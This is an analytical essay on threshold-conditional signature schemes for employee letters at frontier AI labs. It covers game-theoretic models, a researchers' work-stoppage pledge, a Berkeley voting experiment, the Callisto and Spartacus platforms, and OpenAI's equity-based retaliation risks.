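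All these figures assume that people decide independently whether to drop out. A threat from management would violate that assumption. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the head of the department sends a warning at 11:50, after which each person has a 50 percent chance of dropping out, and that dropouts are otherwise rare enough to keep the average dropout rate at 10 percent. Someone who posts her name would then have nearly a 3 percent chance of being in too small a group, several thousand times the bound of 0.000006. The engineer could therefore predict average turnout correctly and still badly underestimate the risk.

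Dependence between people's decisions can also help. If a team is so close-knit that either all of its members post or none do, nobody in it can end up posting alone. But picking a time to post doesn't create that kind of loyalty.

The engineer can weigh these figures against the risk that a custodian's list leaks. If she expects 30 percent of people to drop out independently, a custodian is safer as long as the chance of a harmful leak is below about 5 percent. If she expects 10 percent, the noon call is safer than almost any custodian. But she is unlikely to know the dropout rate beforehand, and a warning from management would make even a known rate a poor guide. If she asks colleagues one by one and writes down who agrees, she has made a list that can leak and still can't be sure that anyone will turn up.

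### Signing a statement and promising to stop work

The custodian can solve the follow-through problem for a letter because publishing the signed statement is the act that people agreed to, so the signers don't have to do anything more. Cashman points out that this isn't true of a promise to attend a strike or protest. After the custodian reveals who promised to take part, those people still have to show up.

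*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, faces this difficulty. Its author took the idea partly from synthetic biologists who agreed to halt work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Signers would walk away from their work on "AI model advancement" once at least *N* employees of each lab had signed. The author suggested seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

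The first step would be a survey asking lab staff whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what was stopping them. If there was enough interest, a secure website would collect pledges under real names and verify each person's employer. The pledge itself mentions only the work stoppage, but *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* also proposes that the website keep the names confidential and release them only if the condition was met. Up to that point, it would work like a social assurance contract.

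After the statement is published, each signer would still have to stop work. She might then find that half of the others had changed their minds. That could also happen with a call to stop work at noon, but here her employer would already have her name. The published list would help somewhat, since she would know whom to contact and people may be reluctant to break a public promise. But a pause of several months gives people many chances to go back to work, so a walkout that starts with 200 people can shrink to a few. Granovetter used strikes as one of his examples because it is risky to be one of only a few strikers.

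The pledge also lets people keep the same promise at very different levels of risk. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* says "walking away" could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, leaving against company policy, or coming to work but refusing to do anything except safety projects. An engineer might defy her manager because she expects 100 colleagues to do the same, then find that 60 of them have only taken annual leave. The paper warns that some people could lose their jobs, and that workers on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

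A work stoppage also has a free-rider problem that a letter may not have. If enough people stop work to slow the labs down, one person who goes back hardly affects the pause, and she gets her salary back. Tabarrok's dike example has the same problem, but here the organizer also can't check who is still off work.

Requiring *N* people at every lab is meant to prevent one company from racing ahead while the others pause, but it lets the least willing lab block the whole plan. If each of the seven labs independently had a 70 percent chance of reaching *N*, all seven would reach it only about 8 percent of the time. xAI, where thezvi found few if any signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, could be enough to stop it. But leaving out the unwilling labs could let them catch up during a long pause. One commenter estimated in May that the labs they considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind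 the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part.

While pledges came in, the website would show a count for each lab, with the labs' names replaced by letters. The author wanted signers to know when the threshold was close so that they could prepare. But employers could see the same counts, and might guess which letter was theirs from the size of the count or when it jumped. A lab that saw the total approaching *N* could warn its staff, or offer the concessions most likely to stop the last few people from signing. A custodian for an ordinary letter has less reason to publish a count, because her signers only need to prepare for publication.

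The threat of a walkout may work even if nobody carries it out, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. But those employees were asking their board for something it could do in a day. The pledge's signers demand nothing that their employers could grant to call it off, so once the condition is met, they have to stop work or break their word. The pause might still accomplish little if progress depends more on computing power than on researchers, as the same commenter suggested. The author replied that labs still needed their researchers but agreed that "the window for researchers to have a major impact may be closing".

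## When do sealed signatures draw more signers than an open letter?

In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman finds that sealed signatures can draw more signers than an open letter if short lists are much more dangerous than long ones and signing takes little trouble. A custodian holds the signatures and publishes them only if enough people sign. Signing takes some trouble even if the letter fails, so someone who expects it to fail may not bother. The threshold also has to be high enough to protect signers but low enough to reach.

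Suppose that in the engineer's safety department of 100, a vanguard of 20 will sign whatever the others do. The other 80 agree with the letter but haven't decided whether to sign. In Cashman's model, they all decide at the same moment, without seeing who else has signed, so his "open letter" differs from one where people can read the names already on the list before deciding.

### What a signer can gain or lose

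Each undecided person gets a benefit *e* from having her name on the published statement. She also suffers some harm from retaliation, *L*(*y*), which shrinks as the number of names *y* grows. The contract has an extra cost, *k*, for the trouble of proving who she is, handing over her signature and satisfying herself that the custodian is genuine. Her payoffs are:

- on an open letter, *e* − *L*(*y*);
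- under the contract, *e* − *L*(*y*) − *k* if the threshold is reached;
- under the contract, −*k* if it isn't.

In Cashman's numerical example, being the only name on the list is a harm of 1, and the harm falls linearly to 0 when the whole department has signed. Each signer therefore suffers a harm of 0.80 on a list of 20 and 0.30 on a list of 70. Signing itself is a harm of 0.06. If being the only name would cost someone a year's pay, signing is as bad for her as losing three weeks' pay. That is a lot for filling in a form, though perhaps not for someone who would worry a great deal about whether the custodian can be trusted.

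Here are the payoffs for an undecided employee who values speaking at 0.35, when the threshold is 70:

| Signers in total | Open letter | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.45 | −0.06 |
| 50 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| 70 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

If each of the 80 undecided employees expects none of the others to sign the open letter, each expects to lose 0.45 by signing, so they all stay silent and the letter stays at 20 names. If each expects all the others to sign, each expects to gain 0.35 by signing, so they all sign and the letter gets 100 names. Both outcomes are stable because no undecided employee would gain by changing her decision alone.

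The contract has the same two stable outcomes, but someone who signs when nobody else does loses only 0.06, because her name stays sealed.

### How small differences in information decide the outcome

To predict which outcome occurs, Cashman uses global games, a method that the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. It assumes that each of the 80 has a slightly different impression of how favourable conditions are, perhaps from a few conversations at lunch.

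An employee with a very gloomy impression stays out whatever she expects the others to do, because she thinks even full turnout would leave her unsafe. One with a very rosy impression signs regardless, because she thinks the vanguard alone is large enough to protect her. A slightly less gloomy employee knows that her gloomiest colleagues will stay out, which may be enough to keep her out too. Likewise, a slightly less rosy employee knows that the most optimistic ones will sign, which may be enough for her to sign. Repeating this argument from both ends narrows the range of impressions for which either choice makes sense. If the impressions are accurate enough, the range shrinks almost to a point, and employees with rosier impressions sign while those with gloomier ones stay out.

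An employee whose impression falls at this cutoff may know the conditions almost exactly, but she can't tell whether most of her colleagues are slightly more or slightly less optimistic than she is. She therefore treats every level of turnout among the 80, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. Whether she signs depends on the average payoff across those levels.

The open letter could have anything from 20 to 100 names. The average harm over that range is 0.40, so the employee who values speaking at 0.35 doesn't sign. Under the contract, the custodian publishes at only 30 of the 80 steps between 20 and 100 names, a share of 0.375. The average harm when the statement is published is 0.15, which leaves the employee 0.20 better off. Her expected gain is 0.375 × 0.20, or 0.075. This exceeds the signing cost of 0.06 by 0.015, so she signs.

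Few employees will work through this chain of reasoning, so the equal weighting is better read as a rule of thumb for someone who has no idea what her colleagues will do. The result also depends on people having private impressions. If they all rely on the same announcement or rumour, it may again be possible for either no one or everyone to sign.

### How much the contract gains

Cashman measures the contract's advantage by how much less people need to value speaking before they will sign. Let *w* be the share of the undecided who must sign for the list to reach the threshold. Here it is 50 out of 80, or 0.625. Let *A* be the average harm at turnouts below the threshold and *B* the average harm at turnouts above it. As long as the threshold protects the people it recruits, the gain is

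*w* × (*A* − *B*) − *k* / (1 − *w*).

The first part is the exposure signers avoid because the custodian never publishes a list with few names. The second part is the burden of signing divided by the share of turnout levels at which she publishes. The division is needed because signers bear that burden whether or not the letter is published, but benefit only if it is.

In the department, *A* is 0.55 and *B* is 0.15. The avoided exposure is 0.625 × 0.40 = 0.25 and the adjusted signing cost is 0.06/0.375 = 0.16, so the gain is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. People sign the open letter if they value speaking at more than 0.40, and the contract if they value it at more than 0.31.

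The theorem compares whole departments in which all the undecided people place the same value on speaking. If they all value it at 0.35, the open letter ends with the 20 names it started with and the contract publishes 100. If they all value it at 0.45, both procedures get 100 names. If they all value it at 0.25, neither draws signers beyond the vanguard. A real department has people of all three kinds, so the difference in turnout would probably be smaller.

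The contract may have a larger advantage over an ordinary open letter, which people sign one at a time. An employee who values speaking at 0.45 would sign in Cashman's simultaneous version. But she might not sign a public list as the twenty-first name, because her harm would be 0.79 until others joined her.

Cashman has a second example in which the vanguard and the number of available supporters both grow as conditions improve. He rates conditions from 0 to 1, with higher numbers being better. People join the contract when conditions are above about 0.618, and the open letter when they are above about 0.643. At 0.63, in a department of 100, the open letter would have about 48 names and the contract about 70. Outside the range between the two thresholds, both procedures attract the same people. He chose the numbers to show that his assumptions can all hold at once, so they can't be used to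 estimate how often a contract would help at a real lab.

The gain also depends on how likely people think publication is. Suppose they put the chance at one in five, instead of the three in eight that equal weighting gives, and expect the same average harms as before. The avoided exposure rises to 0.32, but the adjusted signing cost rises to 0.30, leaving a gain of only 0.02.

### Choosing the threshold

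Cashman calculates the department's gain only for a threshold of 70. The other rows below are new calculations using his formula with different thresholds and a lower signing cost, assuming the model's other conditions still hold.

| Threshold | Value of speaking needed to sign, at a cost of 0.06 | Gain at a cost of 0.06 | Gain at a cost of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
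| 80 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.19 |

At a threshold of 60, the formula by itself gives a gain of 0.08. But each signer on a list of 60 still suffers a harm of 0.40, so the threshold protects only people who value speaking at 0.40 or more, and they would have signed the open letter anyway. Someone who values speaking at 0.35 might still sign in the hope of a much longer list. Cashman's proof doesn't cover her, because a list of exactly 60 is worse for her than no publication.

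At a threshold of 90, the custodian publishes at only an eighth of the turnout levels, so the adjusted signing cost is 0.48. If a department's undecided members value speaking at 0.45, they would sign the open letter but not the contract. The best threshold at this signing cost is about 69.

If the threshold stays at 70, making it easier to sign raises the gain only from 0.09 to 0.10, because 70 names still leave a harm of 0.30 however quick the form is. With a threshold of 80, the same reduction in effort raises the gain from 0.06 to 0.20. An organiser who finds a simpler way to collect signatures should therefore consider raising the threshold.

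All of this assumes that the engineer knows how many people agree with her. Suppose 20 of the 80 undecided people oppose the letter, so that at most 80 people in the department would sign. A threshold of 70 then does 0.11 worse than an open letter, and lowering it to 60 gives a gain of only 0.02. She is estimating her support from a handful of conversations, and if she overestimates it by this much, the contract could end up with fewer names than an open letter.

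An organizer should also avoid rules that stop publication when too many people sign. If the custodian would publish 70 names but not 80, a supporter might hold back for fear of preventing publication. Cashman shows that, among rules that publish all the names or none based only on how many people sign, a plain threshold avoids this problem.

### When the contract only adds a cost

Without safety in numbers, the department's gain would be −0.16, a bigger loss than the 0.06 burden of signing. When a contract fails, the signer avoids some harm, but she also loses the chance to speak and still bears the burden of signing.

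The contract also doesn't help if the vanguard is large enough to reach the threshold alone. The names will then be published whatever the undecided do, so nobody needs protection from being on a short list, and the contract is worse by exactly 0.06. *Pacing the Frontier* may have been close to this case, since so many of its signers had their employers' approval.

The loss is also 0.06 if the custodian publishes failed lists. Someone who signs along with 49 others will then appear on a list of 50, just as she would have on an open letter, and she has had the trouble of signing as well. An organiser might be tempted to do this when a letter gets 65 of the 70 names it needs. If people expect her to, they have no reason to prefer the contract. (Even if she would never do it, people who doubt the custodian's honesty will need a stronger reason to sign.)

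The contract compares better with an open letter that also checks its signers. If proving employment adds 0.06 to an employee's burden of signing under both procedures, the gain in the department rises from 0.09 to 0.15. This may be the fairer comparison at a lab, because an open letter that anyone can sign in an engineer's name isn't worth much. But some of the burden, such as the time spent deciding whether to trust the custodian, arises only under the contract.

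### Does the contract need a vanguard?

Cashman's two papers seem to conflict on whether a vanguard is needed. In *Safe Collective Expression*, a contract can assemble the largest group that would be safe together even if the vanguard is empty. In *Conditional Disclosure*, the prediction that people will sign depends on a vanguard.

Sealed signatures draw more signers when they make signing less risky. *Safe Collective Expression* considers a contract that is free to sign and never leaks, with a custodian who publishes a name only in a group large enough to protect that person. Signing can't leave an employee worse off than abstaining, whether or not her name is published, and it sometimes leaves her better off. Nobody signing is still a stable outcome, but only if people pass up an option that could help them and can't hurt them. Cashman assumes that they won't, so everyone who could be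 safe in the largest group signs.

Even a small loss from signing can undo this argument. Suppose two colleagues would be safe together but not alone, publication is worth 100 to each, and each loses 1 by signing. If each is sure the other won't sign, both abstain. But either would sign if she thought there was more than a 1 percent chance that the other would, so this silence is easy to break. In the department, an undecided employee who values speaking at 0.35 gains about 0.20 on average from publication and loses 0.06 by signing, so she needs to think the chance of publication is above 30 percent. The loss from signing can be large compared with her expected gain even when it is tiny compared with the harm of exposure.

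At a lab, signing always has some downside for the signer, so the second paper is closer to the engineer's problem. Its argument starts from the extreme cases and works inward, so it needs some conditions under which an undecided person would sign whatever the other undecided people did. Without a vanguard, no such conditions exist, because her signature alone can't trigger publication and she still bears the downside of signing. A contract without a vanguard can still succeed if people expect enough others to sign, but the model can no longer rule out that nobody signs because everyone expects the others not to.

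Cashman also has a version for small groups, where a single signature can reach the threshold. It still needs a vanguard, because it assumes that the undecided people can't reach the threshold by themselves. That excludes the engineer's department, where 80 undecided people face a threshold of 70. This version doesn't compare the contract with an open letter either.

The argument requires that the vanguard, which now has 20 members, could in good enough conditions grow large enough to reach the threshold alone and still make signing worthwhile for everyone else. For people who value speaking at 0.35, that means more than 71 of the 100. This can be very unlikely, but the undecided have to think it possible, as they might after a shocking event. Nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter within about a day, although it is unclear how many would have signed regardless of what their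 colleagues did.

A larger vanguard makes people more willing to sign the contract, but it helps the open letter even more. With the threshold at 70 and the signing cost at 0.06, the formula gives:

| Vanguard | Value of speaking needed for the open letter | Value needed for the contract | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.475 | 0.34 | 0.135 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The results for vanguards of 5 and 40 are again new calculations. With 40 committed people, the engineer might as well use an open letter, unless she raises the threshold. With five, the contract has its largest advantage over an open letter, but people need to care more about speaking to sign it. They may also find it hard to believe that the vanguard could grow to 70.

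### Who could go first at a lab?

For public letters, Cashman suggests a vanguard of senior people or people who have already spoken publicly. The engineer could test candidates by asking whether they would sign this exact statement today, even if nobody else did. Someone who first wants to know who else is signing isn't part of the vanguard, however strongly they agree.

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September, but that warning was about the whole industry. They might still decline to sign a complaint that their own lab had cut particular safety tests short, either because they disagree with it or because they don't want to make it publicly.

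The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* are a much larger group, and WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) reported that they included vice presidents at Meta and Google. A vice president's signature can be especially useful because junior staff may reasonably think that a manager who has signed a letter won't punish them for signing it too. However, the signatures are weak evidence of what these people would do without their employers' approval.

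Those who signed *We Will Not Be Divided* by name are probably better candidates for a vanguard, since they were asking their own employers to refuse terms under negotiation. But only about half of the signers gave their names. If the same was true at OpenAI, around 25 employees signed by name, well under 1 percent of the staff. Even *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by only about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, including anonymous signers. A vanguard of 20 percent is therefore optimistic for a whole lab, though a safety department might have unusually many people willing to speak.

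Former employees are the easiest to recruit, and six of the seven named signers of *A Right to Warn* were former employees. But their names may do little to protect people who still work at the lab. If an organizer counts ten former employees towards a threshold of 70, the published list may include only 60 current employees, which is too few to protect them. The organizer could invite former employees to sign separately and count only current staff towards the threshold.

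Seniority raises a similar problem. *Conditional Disclosure* treats all names as equally protective, while Cashman's *Safe Collective Expression* allows for the possibility that some people protect others more than an average colleague would. Cashman suggests that a university contract might require 500 signatures, including 100 from tenured faculty. At a lab, the engineer could ask for 70 names, including at least ten team leads. That would reassure junior staff, but it would also let a few reluctant managers delay publication.

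She also has to decide whether to reveal who is in the vanguard. Its members don't need secrecy, so they could announce that they have signed, which would show the undecided that the letter has some support. But an announcement would alert management to the campaign, and if only three people made it, it might discourage everyone else. If the vanguard signs in secret, as in *Conditional Disclosure*, the undecided have to guess how large it is. Cashman suggests that an organiser first use existing professional ties to secure commitments from protected or already-public supporters, and then approach people she knows less well. The engineer can then truthfully say that some colleagues will sign whatever happens, without naming them.

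## Do people speak more freely when disclosure depends on numbers?

Cashman's model assumes that people hold back when their names will be public, and that some of them will speak if they can wait until enough others join them. A vote among students at the University of California, Berkeley, the closest experiment so far to a social assurance contract, supports both assumptions. However, a smaller share of students put their names to the unpopular view when they could set conditions than when the vote was simply public, which gives organisers a reason for caution. Outside experiments, services that release information only when enough people come forward have mostly struggled to find users.

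### The vote at Berkeley

Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), in *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, held an online vote in October and November 2025, asking 298 undergraduates whether the university should let transgender women compete in women's college sports. The students could vote in favour, vote against or abstain, and knew the totals would go to the chancellor's office. Voting against was the stigmatised choice, since liberals outnumbered conservatives in the sample by ten to one and 80 percent of participants thought it more acceptable on campus to say you were in favour.

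The researchers split the students at random into three groups. After the vote, they sent each group a spreadsheet listing its members. The private group's spreadsheet showed no votes. The public group's showed each member's vote beside their name, with a blank for abstainers. In the threshold group, each student voted and then chose what share of the other voters had to agree with her before her vote appeared. Her vote would always appear at a threshold of 0 percent and never at 100 percent.

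| | Private | Public | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 106 | 105 | 87 |
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Voted against (the stigmatised view) | 43.4% | 22.9% | 42.5% |
| Voted in favour | 34.9% | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| Vote appeared beside their name | 0% | 62.9% | 33.3% |
| Voted against and appeared by name | 0 | 24 (22.9%) | 11 (12.6%) |

(The figures for votes in favour and for named opponents follow from the other percentages in the paper.)

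Public voting cut the share of votes against the proposal by about 20 percentage points. Abstentions rose by 15 points and votes in favour by only 5, so most of the students who changed their behaviour seem to have abstained rather than voted for something they opposed. This reversed the result. The private group rejected the proposal by 46 to 37, and the public group approved it by 42 to 24.

The threshold group voted almost exactly as the private group did, and rejected the proposal by 37 to 35. The sample is small, though. Braghieri and Bursztyn (2025, *Threshold Voting Mechanism*) planned for 1,200 participants when they registered the study, but the campus pool turned out to be much smaller. The share voting against differed by less than one percentage point between the two groups, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 15 points lower to 13 points higher in the threshold group.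 A drop in votes against as large as the one under public voting is therefore unlikely, but a drop half that size is quite possible.

Setting a threshold also took effort. The median student in the threshold group needed 10 minutes to finish, against about 5 in the other two groups, and 13 percent of the threshold group dropped out, compared with 7 or 8 percent in the others. The difference in dropout could be chance, but Cashman's model includes this kind of burden for signing a contract. Counting every dropout as an abstention doesn't change the main result. The abstention rates are then 28 percent in the private and threshold groups and 42 percent in the public group.

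### Why the threshold group produced fewer names

The last row of the table is the most relevant to an organiser who wants names on a letter. In the public group, 24 students voted against the proposal under their own names, compared with 11 in the threshold group. That is about half the rate, even after allowing for the threshold group's smaller size. With so few people, part of the gap may be due to chance.

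Most opponents of the proposal in the threshold group required more agreement than they got. Their median threshold was 75 percent, but they made up 51 percent of the voters. Supporters had a median threshold of 45 percent, and about half of them appeared by name. If three-quarters of the voters had been opponents with the same thresholds, at least half of those opponents would have appeared.

The public group had to choose between voting openly and not voting. The threshold group could also choose to vote and stay hidden, and some students who would have accepted a public vote probably took that option. A social assurance contract doesn't offer it, because the engineer's colleagues can't endorse her letter without permitting their names to be published if enough people sign.

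This makes it hard to say why the threshold group voted so freely. Safety in numbers may have helped, but so may the option to keep their votes private. The instructions told these students that they would first vote anonymously and then decide whether to share their vote, so when they voted they were in nearly the same position as the private group. In the model that Braghieri and colleagues built for the study, the opponents who most fear stigma choose never to appear. The model also includes people who wait for others to agree because agreement suggests that they are right, and a person's threshold alone doesn't show whether they are waiting for that reason or out of fear.

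The thresholds are still useful evidence that people want others to agree with them, and that they want more agreement when their view is unpopular. About 76 percent of the opponents asked for more than half the voters to agree with them, compared with 46 percent of the proposal's supporters, though the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance. Cashman was unsure whether people know how much protection they need well enough to state it. The Berkeley students could at least give a number. The software asked each student whether she would share her vote at one percentage, then moved the figure up or down according to her answer, and only 7 percent of the group went back to revise the result. The answers don't show whether students would have stood by their numbers once their names were released.

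### How far this is from a letter at a lab

The Berkeley rule counted agreeing votes even when they stayed hidden. An opponent who asked for half the voters to agree with her had that condition met, but only ten other opponents appeared by name. This may be enough if she fears looking eccentric, because the totals show that her view is common. It would be much less useful to an engineer whose manager wants to punish someone, because hidden supporters can't draw any of the retaliation. Cashman shows that if safety depends only on a figure the signers can't influence, such as a fixed poll result, a contract can't assemble a larger group than open signing can.

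Hidden votes at Berkeley also counted toward the total for the chancellor, whereas endorsing a letter that falls short is wasted effort. Someone who expected the letter to fail would therefore have less reason to sign than a Berkeley student had to vote, so the high turnout in the threshold group probably makes the contract look more effective than it is.

The penalties also differed, since the spreadsheet went to about a hundred fellow students, who could think less of someone but couldn't fire her. Higher stakes could make a contract more valuable, because more people would avoid signing an open letter. They could also lead people to require more cosigners than any realistic threshold would guarantee, and they would make a leak far more damaging. Braghieri and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single issue at one university, but they suggest that threshold disclosure could help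 people report retaliation or safety violations, which their experiment didn't test.

### Complaints when losing a job costs less

Workplace research provides better evidence on whether fear of retaliation keeps employees quiet. Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, studied large increases in unemployment benefits. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly, so if fear of dismissal suppresses complaints, complaints should rise when benefits do.

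Employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and the increases also led to more violations and penalties, so the extra complaints don't seem to have been mostly frivolous. The effects were concentrated at firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation was more likely. If complaints had risen for an unrelated reason, you would expect a more even pattern.

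This supports the idea that some lab employees are withholding concerns they would raise if they risked less by doing so. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to them than its size, because unemployment benefits are small next to the pay and shares of an engineer at a frontier lab. The study also doesn't test whether people speak more freely when others join them. Higher benefits help a lone complainant as much as the fiftieth signer of a letter, whereas a contract to publish only if enough people sign protects them only from appearing in too small a group.

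A promise of protection may also do little by itself. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety only when employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. Similarly, a threshold of 200 names gives signers little protection if the employer would lose nothing by punishing all 200.

People can even be less inclined to take part when they expect more others to do so. Cashman cites research on Hong Kong by Davide Cantoni and colleagues as evidence of this effect. An employee who hears that a letter already has plenty of support might likewise decide that it doesn't need her. The Berkeley vote couldn't show much of this effect, because students voted without knowing how many others agreed.

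### Callisto's matching system

The most complete record from real-world use comes from Callisto, a nonprofit that serves survivors of sexual assault at American colleges. Its first system, Callisto Campus, worked much like the escrow that Ayres and Unkovic proposed. A student could send a report to her college immediately or hold it until another student named the same person. The college would then receive both reports.

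Survivors who used the system were six times more likely to report their assault, according to Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. The matching can't be credited with all of that difference, because students who open an account on a reporting site are probably more willing to report than those who don't, and the site also let them report without waiting for a match.

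Callisto ended its formal partnerships with colleges in 2019. In Harris's *Interview with Tracy DeTomasi (Callisto)* (2023), DeTomasi, Callisto's leader, said that selling the tool to the college offices that handle these complaints "didn't work". The offices were short of money and didn't want to be early adopters. She thought many also didn't want to uncover cases that could cost their college a great deal, and survivors often distrusted them. The engineer would face the same problem if she asked her lab to host the contract.

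The replacement, Callisto Vault, opened in 2021 and doesn't send anything to the college. A survivor enters something that identifies the offender, such as a phone number or a social media account. When two or more people identify the same offender, a confidential adviser contacts them, and each then decides whether to meet the others, report or do nothing. This gives people a second chance to back out, which a contract's signers don't have. It also means a match may never lead to a joint complaint.

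DeTomasi told Harris that about 15 percent of entries in the pilot matched another entry. Whether that is a lot depends on how many survivors took part. She also said that repeat offenders commit 90 percent of campus assaults and average six each while at college. If both figures are right, and each victim decides independently whether to use the system, only about 4 percent of victims would need to use it to produce a 15 percent match rate. A system that needs only two people can therefore work with very low uptake, unlike a letter that needs 70 people out of a department of 100.

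Callisto has since made the system much more widely available. About 45 campuses had access in mid-2023, and every American college has had it since that autumn. Callisto's *YOU did this! SAAM 2025 Recap* (2025) counted accounts on 477 campuses. These figures don't show how much people use the system. Callisto's *Our Impact* reports that 90 percent of users felt more secure knowing the system existed and 75 percent reported better emotional well-being, but it doesn't give the number of users or matches.

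Good secrecy makes evaluation harder. Callisto's staff can't see which survivors matched, so DeTomasi couldn't say what those survivors went on to do. In 2023 she said the organisation was working on a way to survey them without collecting their email addresses. Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault*, an outside listing of the programme, rates the level of evidence as "Emerging". If a custodian destroyed the records of a failed letter, researchers would have even less to study.

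DeTomasi's account of recruitment is probably more useful to the engineer than the match rate. Students heard about the system, then waited while they debated whether to use it. Some thought an entry would take an hour, when it took about five minutes. Campuses with more student volunteers had more accounts and matches, which she attributed to people trusting their friends. Volunteers may also be more common on campuses where students were already worried about assault. A well-designed contract could still fail if the invitation comes from a stranger.

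Unions and people in entertainment, shipping and bartending had asked about using the system, but Callisto lacked the money to expand. DeTomasi expected many employers to resist it for the same reasons colleges had, and hoped to reach workers through unions and membership organisations instead.

### Spartacus and other pledge platforms

Spartacus.app is much closer to what the engineer needs. People use the website to make conditional commitments, and it shows the number of supporters but hides their names until a campaign reaches its threshold. Its funding page gives the example of Jeremy, a software engineer at a large AI company who worries about dangerous features in the next release. He secretly gathers commitments from colleagues, and the platform reveals their names once enough have signed up. They commit only to joining a group chat to discuss what to do.

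The founders received $34,000 in grants in early 2024 and had a working version by June. Jordan Braunstein, one of the founders, wrote in a 2026 update that he had spent late 2024 and much of 2025 trying to set up pilots with unions and nonprofits, but that small trials "rarely met a success threshold or measurable impact". One developer left in early 2025, and the replacement disappeared in January 2026 in the middle of a promising trial.

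Spartacus then advertised for a new developer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in a notice that mentioned "successful pilots involving unions and AI safety organizations". Braunstein's longer account also mentions some projects that worked, but not how many people signed or what happened afterwards. His account deserves more weight than the notice, since he had little reason to make his own platform look worse than it was.

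A two-person team with almost no money might have failed with any product, so this isn't strong evidence against thresholds. But Braunstein treats the lack of demand as a separate problem from the lack of developers, and a harder one. The most valuable uses arose briefly and at times an outsider couldn't predict, and organisations needed a lot of trust before they would adopt the tool. For most of 2025, he wrote, he kept hearing that no head of an organisation wanted to be the first to work with an obscure startup.

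In 2026 Braunstein turned to AI safety. Nine organisations signed non-binding letters of intent to try Spartacus if it found funding. They included a group planning joint statements on AI safety and a union local of academic workers at Columbia. At the time of his update, Spartacus had enough cash for eight to ten weeks.

Earlier platforms did little better. According to Spartacus.app, The Point raised millions of dollars as a general site for collective action, couldn't make money from it, and became the discount-coupon company Groupon. Two smaller projects, EnsureDone and CollAction, never gained much of a following. *CollAction history and lessons learned* reports that a substantial part of the participants CollAction surveyed joined because they knew others would do the same. Others had already been planning to act, or found it more fun in a group. A platform can therefore reach its threshold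 even if the threshold itself persuaded few people to join.

Neither DeTomasi nor Braunstein describes a workplace letter that reached its threshold and was published with names. Failed letters should stay hidden, but successful ones are published with their signers' names, so a shortage of known successes is informative. Cashman gives workplace examples only to suggest where a contract might fit. One is Wells Fargo, where an independent investigation documented sales pressure, internal complaints and dismissals, but nobody there used such a contract.

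### The experiment nobody has run

No trial has presented the same statement to comparable groups of employees as an open letter, a verified count without names, and a sealed list with a publication threshold. Berkeley's private vote resembled the verified count, and its public vote resembled an open letter that everyone signs at once. However, no group there had to accept publication at a common threshold, and no employer was going to see the names.

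Researchers would need to randomly assign whole departments or companies rather than individuals, because colleagues talk to each other and would all be reading about the same complaint. Each department or company would then give only one result, published or not. Suppose an open letter gets 70 names in 20 percent of departments and a sealed one does in 50 percent. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 36 departments for each procedure, or 108 for all three, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. No single lab is likely to have that many departments of a suitable size.

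They should count published names as well as signatures. The threshold rule at Berkeley looks successful judged by votes against the proposal, but disappointing judged by the number of named opponents. A fourth group, whose names would be published even if the letter failed, would show whether people care about their names staying private in that case or just like having a target. Cashman suggests varying this privacy protection separately, along with the size of the vanguard, the threshold and how much people trust the custodian.

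A trial that exposed real employees to dismissal would be hard to justify. A laboratory experiment could instead take away part of volunteers' payment if their names are published, and take less the longer the list is. That would test whether people respond to the threshold as the model predicts. But because the researchers would set the penalty, they couldn't learn whether a real employer punishes signers less when the list is long.

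## How can an AI lab punish signers, and does a larger group protect them?

If an employee signs a letter, her lab can fire her without mentioning the letter, or punish her in other ways. A publication threshold helps her only if a longer list makes these punishments less likely or less effective. Earlier campaigns at technology companies suggest that long lists protect most signers, though the organisers have fared much worse.

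### Pay that depends on staying on good terms

Much of a lab researcher's pay comes as equity that vests, or becomes hers, in instalments, often over four years. If the lab fires her 18 months into a four-year grant worth $2 million, she loses the $1.25 million that hasn't vested. The lab needs no special clause for this, because unvested equity normally lapses when someone leaves for any reason.

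An employee owns her vested equity, but it is hard to sell while the company is private. She can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, and the company may decide who takes part. The company would lose most of that control if it went public.

Until May 2024, OpenAI used vested equity to keep former employees quiet. It asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that they had promised this. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the promise, could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team that spring, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost his family about 85 percent of its net worth.

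Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms on 17 May. The next day, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then reported that his signature was on 2023 papers for the company that held the staff's equity, and that these papers allowed OpenAI to cancel that equity. She also found that OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign and had warned that refusing could shut them out of future share sales.

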